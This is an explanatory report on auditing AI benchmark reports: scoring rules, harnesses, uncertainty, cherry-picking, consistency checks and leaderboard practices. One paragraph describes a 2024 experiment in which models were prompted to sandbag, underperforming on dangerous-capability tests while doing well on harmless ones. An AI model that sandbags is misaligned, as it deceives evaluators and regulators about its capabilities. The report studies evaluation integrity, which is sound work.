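# Auditing how AI performance results are reported and framed

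## What an AI performance report contains and who produces it

A performance report is any document that tells others how well an AI system did. Examples include a company's launch post for a new model, a system card (the longer technical document that often comes with a launch), an academic paper, an entry on a public leaderboard, and a sales brochure that quotes a performance figure. Most of these reports rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove from which surveyors measured heights. Companies now advertise with benchmark scores, and the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including the one for identifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

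A performance report can mislead readers even if every figure in it is correct. The producer of a report is whoever decides which results to include, under what conditions to obtain them, what to compare them with and how to describe them. Together, these decisions make up the reporting design. Checking the calculations does not test the design, so the design needs a separate audit.

### From a test run to a sentence

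An invented example shows where the decisions are made. A company called Norvane launches a language model called Tern with the sentence "Tern solves nearly four in five real-world software problems, a new state of the art." "State of the art" means the best result published so far.

Norvane first had to decide which version of Tern to test. A company usually has several versions of a model at once, which differ in size, age and how much they can reason before answering. Norvane tested the largest version at its longest reasoning setting, but most customers will get a smaller, faster version under the same name. Meta may have gone further with Llama 4, a model family it released in 2025. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark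 Trap* (2026).

Norvane ran Tern on twelve benchmarks and chose to lead with one, a set of 200 bugs from public software projects, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. Readers often can't tell from a benchmark's name alone what was measured. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark. The figure is the accuracy on the advanced part of a subset called MATH-500, as it appears in a collection of results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models.

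A model cannot repair software by itself. It needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory during a test and collects its answers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its harness together. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. Changing only the harness shifts scores on it by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of most developers. Norvane built a harness to suit the way Tern works. Tern solves 64% of the bugs at the first attempt with that harness and 58% with a standard public one.

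Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, reasoning time or repeated attempts. An old, simple form is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester asks the model to work through intermediate steps before answering. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a 2024 essay on launch posts, found that OpenAI had used it to obtain 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The other models in the comparison did not use it, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% without it. Norvane elicited Tern's performance by letting it try each bug five times.

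With five attempts per task, somebody must say what counts as success. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which looks almost the same on the page, requires all k attempts to succeed. If attempts at a task succeed independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Anthropic's example is an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and gets three tries. Its pass^3 is about 42%, and by the first formula its pass@3 is about 98%. Which measure matters depends on the use. A programmer who can test five proposed repairs and keep the one that works may care about pass@5, whereas an airline whose agent rebooks passengers needs something closer to pass^k. Under a third rule, majority voting, the system answers several times and only its most frequent answer counts. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with B, B, D, B and A, and the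 right answer is D, it fails under majority voting but passes under pass@5.

Tern made a thousand attempts in all, five at each of 200 bugs, and they yield several true scores.

| Scoring rule | Bugs that count as solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only (pass@1) | 128 of 200 | 64% |
| At least one of five attempts (pass@5) | 156 of 200 | 78% |
| All five attempts (pass^5) | 96 of 200 | 48% |

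Putting Tern's average of 64% into the first formula would give a pass@5 of over 99%. The actual figure is much lower because the bugs differ in difficulty. Tern fails on 44 of them every time, so further attempts do not help with those. The formula has to be applied to each task separately.

Each of these scores is also uncertain, since another 200 bugs of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For a share p of n tasks, a common approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 128 out of 200 gives 64% plus or minus 6.7 points, or roughly 57% to 71%. The approximation treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool, an assumption most benchmarks don't fully meet. NIST, the US standards institute, tested a more elaborate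 statistical model on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and reports that it often measures the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Even rough intervals help readers avoid overinterpreting small differences between scores. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling settings for one open model on GPQA Diamond, a science test of 198 questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

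Norvane next needed a baseline, which is the system, person or earlier result with which a score is compared. It chose Plover, a rival model whose maker had published a first-attempt score of 70%, and compared that with Tern's 78%, which came from five attempts. On the first attempt alone, Tern scored 64% to Plover's 70%, and with only 200 bugs, even that gap is too small to settle which model is better.

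Norvane started the chart's vertical axis at 65%. Tern's bar is therefore 13 units tall and Plover's is 5, which makes Tern look more than twice as good when it leads by eight points. The last step was to write the sentence. The 78% figure is correct (156 of 200), and "nearly four in five" is a fair way to put it, but the sentence leaves out the five attempts and describes 200 bugs that happened to come with ready-made tests as "real-world software problems".

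Readers of real reports can seldom retrace these steps. Reuel and colleagues collected public results for 5,816 models and checked whether each result came with the few basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length and the temperature (how random the model's word choices are). At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection had results from both the developer and an outside tester. The outside testers' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' records included none. Much of the collection was converted automatically or taken from copies of leaderboards, so a setting that a company published in a footnote may be counted as missing, but the shortfall is too large for this to explain all of it.

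### Who the producers are and what they gain

AI companies write the most widely read reports. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. They argue that launch posts and press releases now largely define the state of the art for both researchers and the public, as peer-reviewed papers once did. High scores attract customers and investors, and companies spend money to achieve them. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

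A company may also want a low score if a capability would bring regulation or delay a release. Researchers call deliberately understating a capability sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their performance on harmless ones. The experiment showed that sandbagging is possible, but it is not evidence that any company has done it.

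Academics need publications, and a new method is easier to publish if it beats the previous best. Eriksson and colleagues quote critics who complain that the field is "turning into a giant leaderboard". The same pressure rewards weak baselines, because a new method looks better beside an old one that nobody tuned. It can also reward low scores, since a paper in which a celebrated model fails at something easy will attract readers.

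Outside evaluators, such as non-profit organisations, commercial testers and government institutes, have less at stake in any one model's success, but they do depend on attention, money and access. *VERA-MH* (2026), which introduces a test of AI systems in mental health, acknowledges that a benchmark can bring its makers publicity and funding, especially if it comes out together with a new model. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built, and then used it to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until the release, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. These facts don't make the o3 score false, but a reader would have wanted to know them.

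Vendors build products on other companies' models and sell them to hospitals, banks or schools. They benefit when a buyer assumes that a general score guarantees similar performance on the buyer's own work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guideline in January 2026, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. These readers will rarely rerun a test. AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results, now produce reports too. They have no financial stake in a high score, but their developers may have trained or instructed them to seek one.

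Guidance for testers does not always cover reporting. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its best-practice document on automated testing.

Incentives are a reason to look for distortion, but they do not show that scores are distorted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for distortion by estimating each model's general capability twice, once from benchmarks on which a leading developer had publicly reported a result and once from the rest. If developers tuned their models to the benchmarks they advertise, or published only flattering scores, the first estimate should be higher. The paper found no statistically significant evidence of either. This counts against the more cynical accounts, but the test is blunt because one public report by one developer put a benchmark in the first group for every model,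 which would dilute an effect confined to particular companies.

### Faulty tests, contaminated models and distorted reports

A misleading score can originate in the test, the model or the report. Leech and colleagues (2024) sort questionable practices in machine learning into four groups: contamination, cherry-picking, misreporting and amplifiers.

Contamination means that a model was trained on benchmark questions or answers, intentionally or not. The model may then recall answers instead of solving the problems. Eriksson and colleagues describe a test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. One defence is to keep the questions from developers, as NIST does in a new programme that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches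 AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The producer of a report is responsible for cherry-picking and misreporting. Norvane cherry-picked when it ran twelve benchmarks and led with the most flattering one, and its failure to mention the five attempts comes close to misreporting. Missing documentation acts as an amplifier, adding no error of its own but making other errors larger or harder to catch. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study in which only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for repeating the results.

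An agent can also fail because the test is faulty. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader checked one particular location. Even a capable agent could fail these tasks. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the grader marked it as a failure.

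These problems need different remedies. A faulty test needs repair, and a contaminated model has to be tested on new questions. A distorted report may be fixable without a new test, by adding the missing results or labeling the chart honestly. The problems overlap when a producer knows of a fault and doesn't disclose it. In an October 2024 study of 30 models, which Eriksson and colleagues also cite, the developers of only nine had reported how much the training and test data overlapped.

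Organizations can distort performance results without meaning to. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google's cloud service, it noticed that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies and got different scores, partly because some hosts cut answers short. If either organization had published its results without checking them, it would have understated a model's ability.

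A comparison made in good faith can also make a model look better than it is. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with the scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier, although OpenAI was by then selling a stronger version. Chan does not think the choice was unreasonable, and notes that OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores. Anthropic even mentioned in a footnote to its report that Microsoft researchers had claimed higher scores for GPT-4. Chan read the Microsoft team's source code and found that they had simply used the newer version, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had results.

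## Checking the numbers and auditing the design of a report

An outsider can examine a performance report by checking its numbers or by auditing its design. When Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4, OpenAI was already selling a stronger version of GPT-4. Recalculating the scores would not have revealed this, but auditing the design of the comparison would have.

A numerical check tests whether each figure in a report is correct, by recalculating it or running the test again. A design audit examines whether the producer's choices give readers a fair picture, and the auditor can assume that every figure is correct. The auditor looks at the published results as a set and asks what rule the producer followed, openly or not, in deciding which results to publish. The auditor also asks what readers will conclude from them. Courts and regulators face a similar problem with statements that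 are literally true but misleading.

Suppose a company tests its new model and a rival on twelve benchmarks. These are the new model's leads in percentage points, from best to worst:

+6, +5, +4, +4, +3, 0, 0, 0, −3, −4, −5, −6

The company's launch post shows the first six of the twelve benchmarks. An outside laboratory reruns those six and gets the same leads, so the post passes a numerical check. On those six, the new model wins five times and ties once, with an average lead of 22/6, or 3.7 points. Over all twelve, it wins five times, ties three times and loses four times, with an average lead of 4/12, or 0.3 points. More reruns of the same six would measure the 3.7 more precisely but would not show the results on the other six.

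A design auditor who obtains the missing results can test how the company chose its benchmarks. There are 924 ways to pick six benchmarks from twelve, and only three of them contain all five wins and one of the ties. A random draw would therefore produce a set this favorable with a probability of 1 in 308. Either the company chose after seeing the results, or the six benchmarks have something in common that suits its model.

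The second possibility can be innocent. If the first six benchmarks all test programming and the other six test translation, the company may have been describing a programming tool. The chart would then be fair under the heading "better at programming" but not under "beats its rival". The figures are the same under either heading, so checking them would give the same result for both.

### Comparing published scores with outside reruns

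Outside checks of reported scores are still uncommon. Only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) included any third-party evaluation, according to *The novelty exposed* (2026). Epoch AI has done such a check for the science test GPQA Diamond, comparing developers' published scores with scores from its own runs.

For each of eight developers, the comparison uses the best-performing model that Epoch AI had tested itself. Most of the published scores came from release papers, blog posts and model documentation. Mistral had published no GPQA score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

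The statistical test uses the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from its true value by chance. Epoch AI divided the gap between the published score and its own by the standard error of its own score to get a value called z. For GPT-5, the gap is 85.7 − 84.5 = 1.2 points and the standard error is 2.2, so z is 0.55. The p-value, calculated from z, is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if both scores came from the same distribution. A p-value under 0.05 would have counted as a significant difference.

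| Model | Published score (%) | Independent score (%) | Standard error | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.54 |
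| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0.32 |

No p-value comes close to 0.05. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation seems rare and found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by majority voting.

This is good evidence that developers did not invent their scores, but weaker evidence that they did not inflate them modestly. With a standard error of 2.2 points, a gap is significant only if it reaches 1.96 × 2.2, or about 4.3 points, and a true inflation of exactly that size would still go undetected about half the time. The 1.5 points that OpenAI gained on MMLU by having GPT-4o reason step by step would have gone unnoticed.

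The standard error is also larger than this comparison requires. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which yields 3,168 answers. If chance variation in the answers were the only source of error, the standard error for a score of 84.5% would be at most about 0.6 points. A standard error of 2.2 points makes sense only if it also covers chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. That chance matters when judging a model's general ability in science, but much less here, because the developers and Epoch AI presumably used the same 198 questions. Comparing results question by question, with several runs on each side, could detect a much smaller gap, but it would require the developers' individual answers.

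Testing each model separately also hides a pattern in the gaps. Excluding Mistral, whose score came from a third party, six of the seven published scores are higher than the independent ones, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. If gaps in either direction were equally likely, at least six of the seven would be positive with probability 8/128, or about 0.06. That just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but with only seven models, all seven gaps would have had to be positive to meet it. The excess is small, and developers might produce it in good faith because they know their own models' best settings.

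One row of the table seems to contain the wrong figure. It lists 74.9% as the published score of Claude Opus 4.1, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) reports that number for an earlier model, Opus 4, without extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers). Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) states that the advertised Opus 4.1 score came from runs with extended thinking. Willison, who had Opus 4.1 transcribe Anthropic's chart, gives that score as 80.9% in *Claude Opus 4.1*.

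A score of 80.9% would be 7.7 points higher than the independent 73.2%, with a p-value of about 0.02. This would not show that Anthropic inflated anything, since the independent runs may not have used extended thinking. Epoch AI's later entry, *Claude Opus 4.1*, lists 77%. But the row is not a test of the score in Anthropic's launch post. Without that row, five of six published scores are higher than the independent ones, and the probability rises to 0.11.

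The check covers one benchmark and one model per developer, and Epoch AI reports a mismatch that is not in the table. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings.

GPQA Diamond also leaves a producer relatively few decisions, because the model reads a question and picks a letter. A producer testing an agent has much more room to raise the score. The top scores on GPQA Diamond are too close to 100% for anyone to inflate them by much. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models, no longer covers new releases, and its top scores were about 95% in September 2026.

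A wider comparison suggests the opposite. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?*, last updated in March 2026, compares 194 developer-reported scores on 15 benchmarks with independent scores for the same models. The developers' scores are 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), and the gap is about the same for American and Chinese companies.

The sample is much larger, but the matching is looser. A language model was used to help decide which models, benchmarks and test methods counted as the same. The project's own audit found 27 methodological problems, including a bias towards reasoning variants of models. SPAR Research's *How We Built This* also presents a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is inconsistent with the reported average of 5.0. Developers probably report somewhat higher scores than outsiders do, but it is unclear how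 much higher, and differences in settings may explain much of the gap.

Both comparisons start from scores that developers chose to publish. A developer that ran twelve benchmarks and accurately reported only its best three would get a perfect result in both.

### Testing whether a percentage is possible

Some numerical checks don't need a rerun. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a way to check whether a reported average is possible given the number of observations, which it calls granularity-related inconsistency of means. If 20 people each rate something with a whole number from 1 to 5, their total is a whole number, so the average moves in steps of 1/20, or 0.05. It can be 3.45 or 3.50, but a paper that reports 3.47 contains a mistake somewhere. Brown and Heathers applied the test to recent psychology articles. Of the 71 that gave enough information, about half contained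 at least one average that appeared impossible.

The method also works for percentages, according to *GRIM*, the guide to scrutiny, a software package that automates it. It can therefore test benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 85.7% on GPQA Diamond. The benchmark has 198 questions, according to both *GPQA*, from the documentation of the testing tool Inspect, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

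A score of 85.7% cannot come from a single run on the full 198-question test, because 169 correct answers give 85.4% and 170 give 85.9%. It cannot be the average of two runs either, since 339 correct answers out of 396 give 85.6% and 340 give 85.9%. It could be the average of three runs, since 509 correct answers out of 594 give 85.7%.

OpenAI probably averaged several runs, which is good practice. Other figures in the post fit this, since five of the eight GPQA scores in its table are impossible in a single run of all 198 questions. But the arithmetic doesn't rule out other explanations. A tester who dropped two questions and ran the remaining 196 once would also get 85.7% from 168 correct answers.

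OpenAI discloses that GPT-5 had no tools and used high reasoning effort, but neither this post nor the main announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), gives the number of runs. Readers might once have checked *simple-evals*, the test code OpenAI released to be open about its accuracy figures, but OpenAI stopped updating it for new models in July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out. The missing information would fit in one line. For example, *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard page from another developer, Liquid AI, states that each model attempts each question five times and that the score is the share of correct answers among all 990.

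A granularity check can catch more errors when the test is small and the score is reported to more decimal places. With 198 questions and one decimal place, a single run can produce only about a fifth of the percentages that could be reported, so the check has a good chance of catching a wrong figure. With 1,000 questions or more, a single run can produce all of them, so the check finds nothing. It would also have found nothing if OpenAI had rounded its score to 86%.

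Reports that give several related scores allow a stricter test. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, developed one for programs that sort cases into two groups. Suppose a program screens 100 ill and 200 healthy patients. It reportedly identifies 90% of the ill correctly (its sensitivity) and 80% of the healthy (its specificity), with an accuracy of 85%. The first two scores imply that it classified about 90 + 160 = 250 of the 300 patients correctly, which is an accuracy of 83%. Rounding cannot explain the difference. Someone probably averaged the 90% and the 80% and mislabeled the result as accuracy.

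The software by Fazekas and Kovács searches the possible counts of correct answers for a combination that yields all the reported scores. If none exists, there is certainly an inconsistency, but the error may lie in the scores or in the checker's assumptions about the test. In an earlier project, they applied a similar method to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina. From the results, they concluded that most of the papers ranked programs by figures that readers cannot compare directly, even though all the papers used the same set of test images.

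### Accuracy, completeness and presentation

Financial auditors have long separated these questions. They treat a company's accounts as a set of claims by its managers, called assertions, and test each one separately. These include accuracy (the amounts are right), completeness (the accounts include everything they should), and presentation (the items are classified and described so that a reader can understand them). If a company records every sale correctly but leaves out a large loan, its sales figures are accurate but its accounts are seriously incomplete.

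Auditors test accuracy and completeness in opposite directions. To test accuracy, a financial auditor picks an entry in the accounts and traces it back to an invoice. This will never uncover a loan left out of the accounts, because there is no entry to start from. To test completeness, the auditor starts with outside records, such as the bank's, and looks for each item in the accounts. For an AI report, rerunning a published benchmark is a test of accuracy. To test completeness, an auditor needs a list of the tests that the producer ran or planned to run, and then has to find out what happened to each.

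Accounting rules define what a full set of accounts contains, but AI companies have no generally accepted standard for which of their many test runs belong in a launch post, and few readers would want them all. The auditor therefore has to judge whether a performance report is complete by what it claims. A company that says its model is better than a rival's should show the tests that compared the two, including those where the rival scored higher. It can leave out trial runs made to get the test software working.

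A report can support one of its claims better than another, as GPT-5's launch material did. OpenAI claimed a new state of the art in real-world coding, with 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It had left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run reliably on its systems, and it disclosed this and listed them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Opus 4.1 with a score of 74.5% on all 500. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing problems, its score would have been 71.5%, and if it had solved them all, 76.1%. The published score may be accurate, but it does not settle whether GPT-5 was ahead of Opus 4.1.

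In the text of the same post, OpenAI highlights GPT-5's 96.7% on the telecom part of τ2-bench, a test of customer service with tools, and adds that no model had exceeded 49% when the benchmark came out. The table at the end of the post also covers the airline and retail parts. GPT-5 beats o3, an older OpenAI model, by 38.5 points on telecom and 0.9 on retail, but trails it on airline, 62.6% to 64.8%. OpenAI did not hide these results, and GPT-5 is still well ahead on a plain average of the three parts, 80.1% to 67.7%. But that whole lead comes from telecom, and someone who reads only the text will not learn that o3 did better on airline.

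A report can also pass a design audit and fail a numerical check. A company could announce its twelve benchmarks in advance, publish all twelve results with their settings and describe them soberly, but still report false scores because a fault in its grading software marks some wrong answers as right. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores may be a mild real case. Epoch AI states how it chose the models, includes the rows that go against the general pattern and lists the comparison's limitations, but the figure for Opus 4.1 appears to belong to another model. Correcting that number would fix the comparison. The launch post with six of twelve benchmarks has no wrong numbers, so fixing it would require adding the missing results.

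Anyone who vouches for a report should therefore say which examination they did. If the company in the first example printed "independently verified" under its chart of six benchmarks, the words would be true, and readers would trust its 3.7-point lead more.

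## Which results are published and which are left out

A company that shows results for only six of its twelve benchmarks may be doing selective reporting, which means publishing some results and withholding others because of how they turned out. Norvane, the invented company that launched the model Tern, could do this by leaving out the benchmarks on which Tern did badly. It could also test ten versions of Tern and publish only the best version's score. Or it could test one version several times and publish only the best run, or only the part of the benchmark that suited Tern.

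Outsiders can detect dropped benchmarks by comparing the lists in two launch posts, but there is usually no public record of privately tested versions or discarded runs.

### Choosing among benchmarks

Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these releases, 112 mentioned at least one. After merging minor variants of the same test, the researchers counted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) each appeared in only one developer's releases, leaving 85 that two or more developers used. Among the 146, 89 (38.5% of all benchmarks) appeared in a single release, and the other 57 appeared in more than one release from the same developer.

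The most frequently mentioned benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Someone comparing two new models from their launch posts may therefore find few benchmarks in both.

Some developers also write the tests they report. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had created or helped create and then used to report its own model's score. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A developer can favour its own models before anyone runs the test, by choosing the kind of task they do well.

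Much of this variety has innocent explanations. The 139 releases include models that produce images, audio or video, and a test of image generation does not apply to a programming model. About 28% of the benchmarks came out during 2025 itself, so other developers had only months to adopt them. Developers also sell to different customers, so they have reason to emphasise different skills.

Baack and colleagues could not observe withheld results, so their data don't distinguish a developer that ran a benchmark and disliked the score from one that never ran it. They also read only the announcements, not the longer technical documents, where a missing result may well appear. The 63.2% therefore measures how hard it is to compare models, not the share of companies that hide bad scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides the best available test of whether developers advertise the benchmarks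 that flatter their models. It compared advertised and unadvertised benchmarks and found no significant effect.

It is easier to measure how much a producer could gain by selecting results. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* for methods that predict future values, such as next month's sales, from past ones. Papers in that field typically test a new method on three to six datasets. The researchers ran thirteen methods on thirteen datasets, then searched for the subset that made each method look best.

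Four datasets, which the study describes as the usual number, can be selected in 715 ways. Six of the thirteen methods (46%) came first in at least one of these selections, and ten (77%) could reach the top three. With three datasets, seven methods could come first and twelve could reach the top three. With six datasets, ten could still reach the top three. Two neural-network methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but an author could present Informer as the best method on five datasets and TCN on six.

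These figures show what an author who had all the results could do, not that any author did it. But Roque and colleagues also count random choices as cherry-picking, with good reason, because a researcher who innocently picks four familiar datasets can end up with a flattering set. They estimate that using six datasets instead of three reduces the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%. A launch post with a dozen benchmarks gives more protection against this error than a paper with four datasets, but its producer also has hundreds of benchmarks to choose from.

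### Choosing among versions of a model

A developer near the end of its work usually has several candidate versions of a model. Testing them all and releasing the best is sensible, but publishing the same score that was used to choose it is misleading, because the highest of several scores tends to be partly luck.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose a developer tests k versions of equal quality, and their scores are independent draws from a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). Let Φ(x) be the probability that one draw lies less than x standard deviations above the average. All k draws lie below that point with probability Φ(x)^k. The best score is as likely to be above as below x when

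Φ(x)^k = 1/2, or Φ(x) = (1/2)^(1/k).

The median best score is x = 1.50 for k = 10, where Φ(x) = 0.933, and x = 1.95 for k = 27, where Φ(x) = 0.975. The average best score is slightly higher. It is the integral of x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1), where φ is the height of the bell curve at x.

| Versions tested | Average gain from publishing the best, in standard deviations | Gain in points if one standard deviation is 11 points |
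|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten versions. Going from one version to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, and going from ten to 27 adds less than 0.5. The gain is smaller if the scores are positively correlated. When the correlation between every pair of scores is 0.5, each figure in the middle column falls by about 30%.

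The figure of 11 points comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by a company called LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that sports statisticians also use. On its scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

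A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer A about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited LMArena's leaderboard using records of about two million votes on 243 models. LMArena had let some developers test several versions of a model under disguised names and publish the rating of only one. In head-to-head comparisons collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. A separate leaderboard for image understanding had another 16 from Meta. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories and inferred that LMArena had told only some developers about private testing.

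The researchers could not see the ratings of Meta's private versions, so the 27 is only a count of tests and doesn't show how much Meta gained. To estimate the possible gain, they submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were roughly plus or minus 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. Chance could therefore easily produce a gap of 17, and a developer could have published the 1069 and left out the 1052.

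They also submitted two candidate versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059 points, with nine models in between. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked. However, the paper presents these ratings as the highest and lowest obtained, so chance is a somewhat more likely explanation than that figure alone suggests.

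Singh and colleagues' simulation is harder to accept. A summary in the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20 versions. More versions cannot produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions. By the arithmetic above, a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires 27. Both are far above the 11 points that the experiment with identical models suggests.

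In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected to this part in particular, rejecting the 100-point gain and calling the numbers in the original plot unrelated to Chatbot Arena. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical rebuttal, explains that the assumed variance determines the whole result. Its own simulation of 50 identical submissions found a gain of 10 points. A gain of that size corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points, which is plausible for models with many votes.

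The rebuttal is right about identical models, but developers submit versions that differ. If the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 11, the observed ratings have a standard deviation of √(25² + 11²), or about 27 points. The best observed rating will then be about 55 points above the average. Luck accounts for only about 9 of those points, and the other 46 reflect voters' real preference for that version. A rival that submits only one version can't pick the best of many, so it can rank lower even if its models are better on average, as Singh and colleagues also show in a simulation.

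LMArena first answered that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases, and so prevents developers from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found this disappointing, because a developer can still use the scores to choose which model to release and leave the other scores unpublished. His objection is correct because LMArena's rule, though it usefully ties a score to a product, does not reveal how many candidates the developer tried. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, LMArena also said that it tries to meet every developer's request for testing within its capacity, and that it was reviewing some of the paper's recommendations.

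Developers had unequal chances in the share of votes their models received, as well as in the number of submissions. Singh and colleagues measured the sampling rate, which is the share of a day's votes that involve a given model. It reached 34% for models from Google and OpenAI but never exceeded 3.3% for those from Reka, a small startup. More votes make a model's rating more precise and give its developer more of visitors' prompts, which it can use for training. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's final training from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little.

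LMArena disputes Singh and colleagues' account of which models received the votes. It says open models received 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributes to their paper, and accuses the paper of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper reports 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, whose developers also share more about how they made them. Counting both groups as open gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

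The operator of a leaderboard also decides which models stay on it. Singh and colleagues found that LMArena had almost stopped sampling 205 models without announcing it, although its official list of retired models contained only 47. An old rating may therefore rest on votes against opponents that have since been retired.

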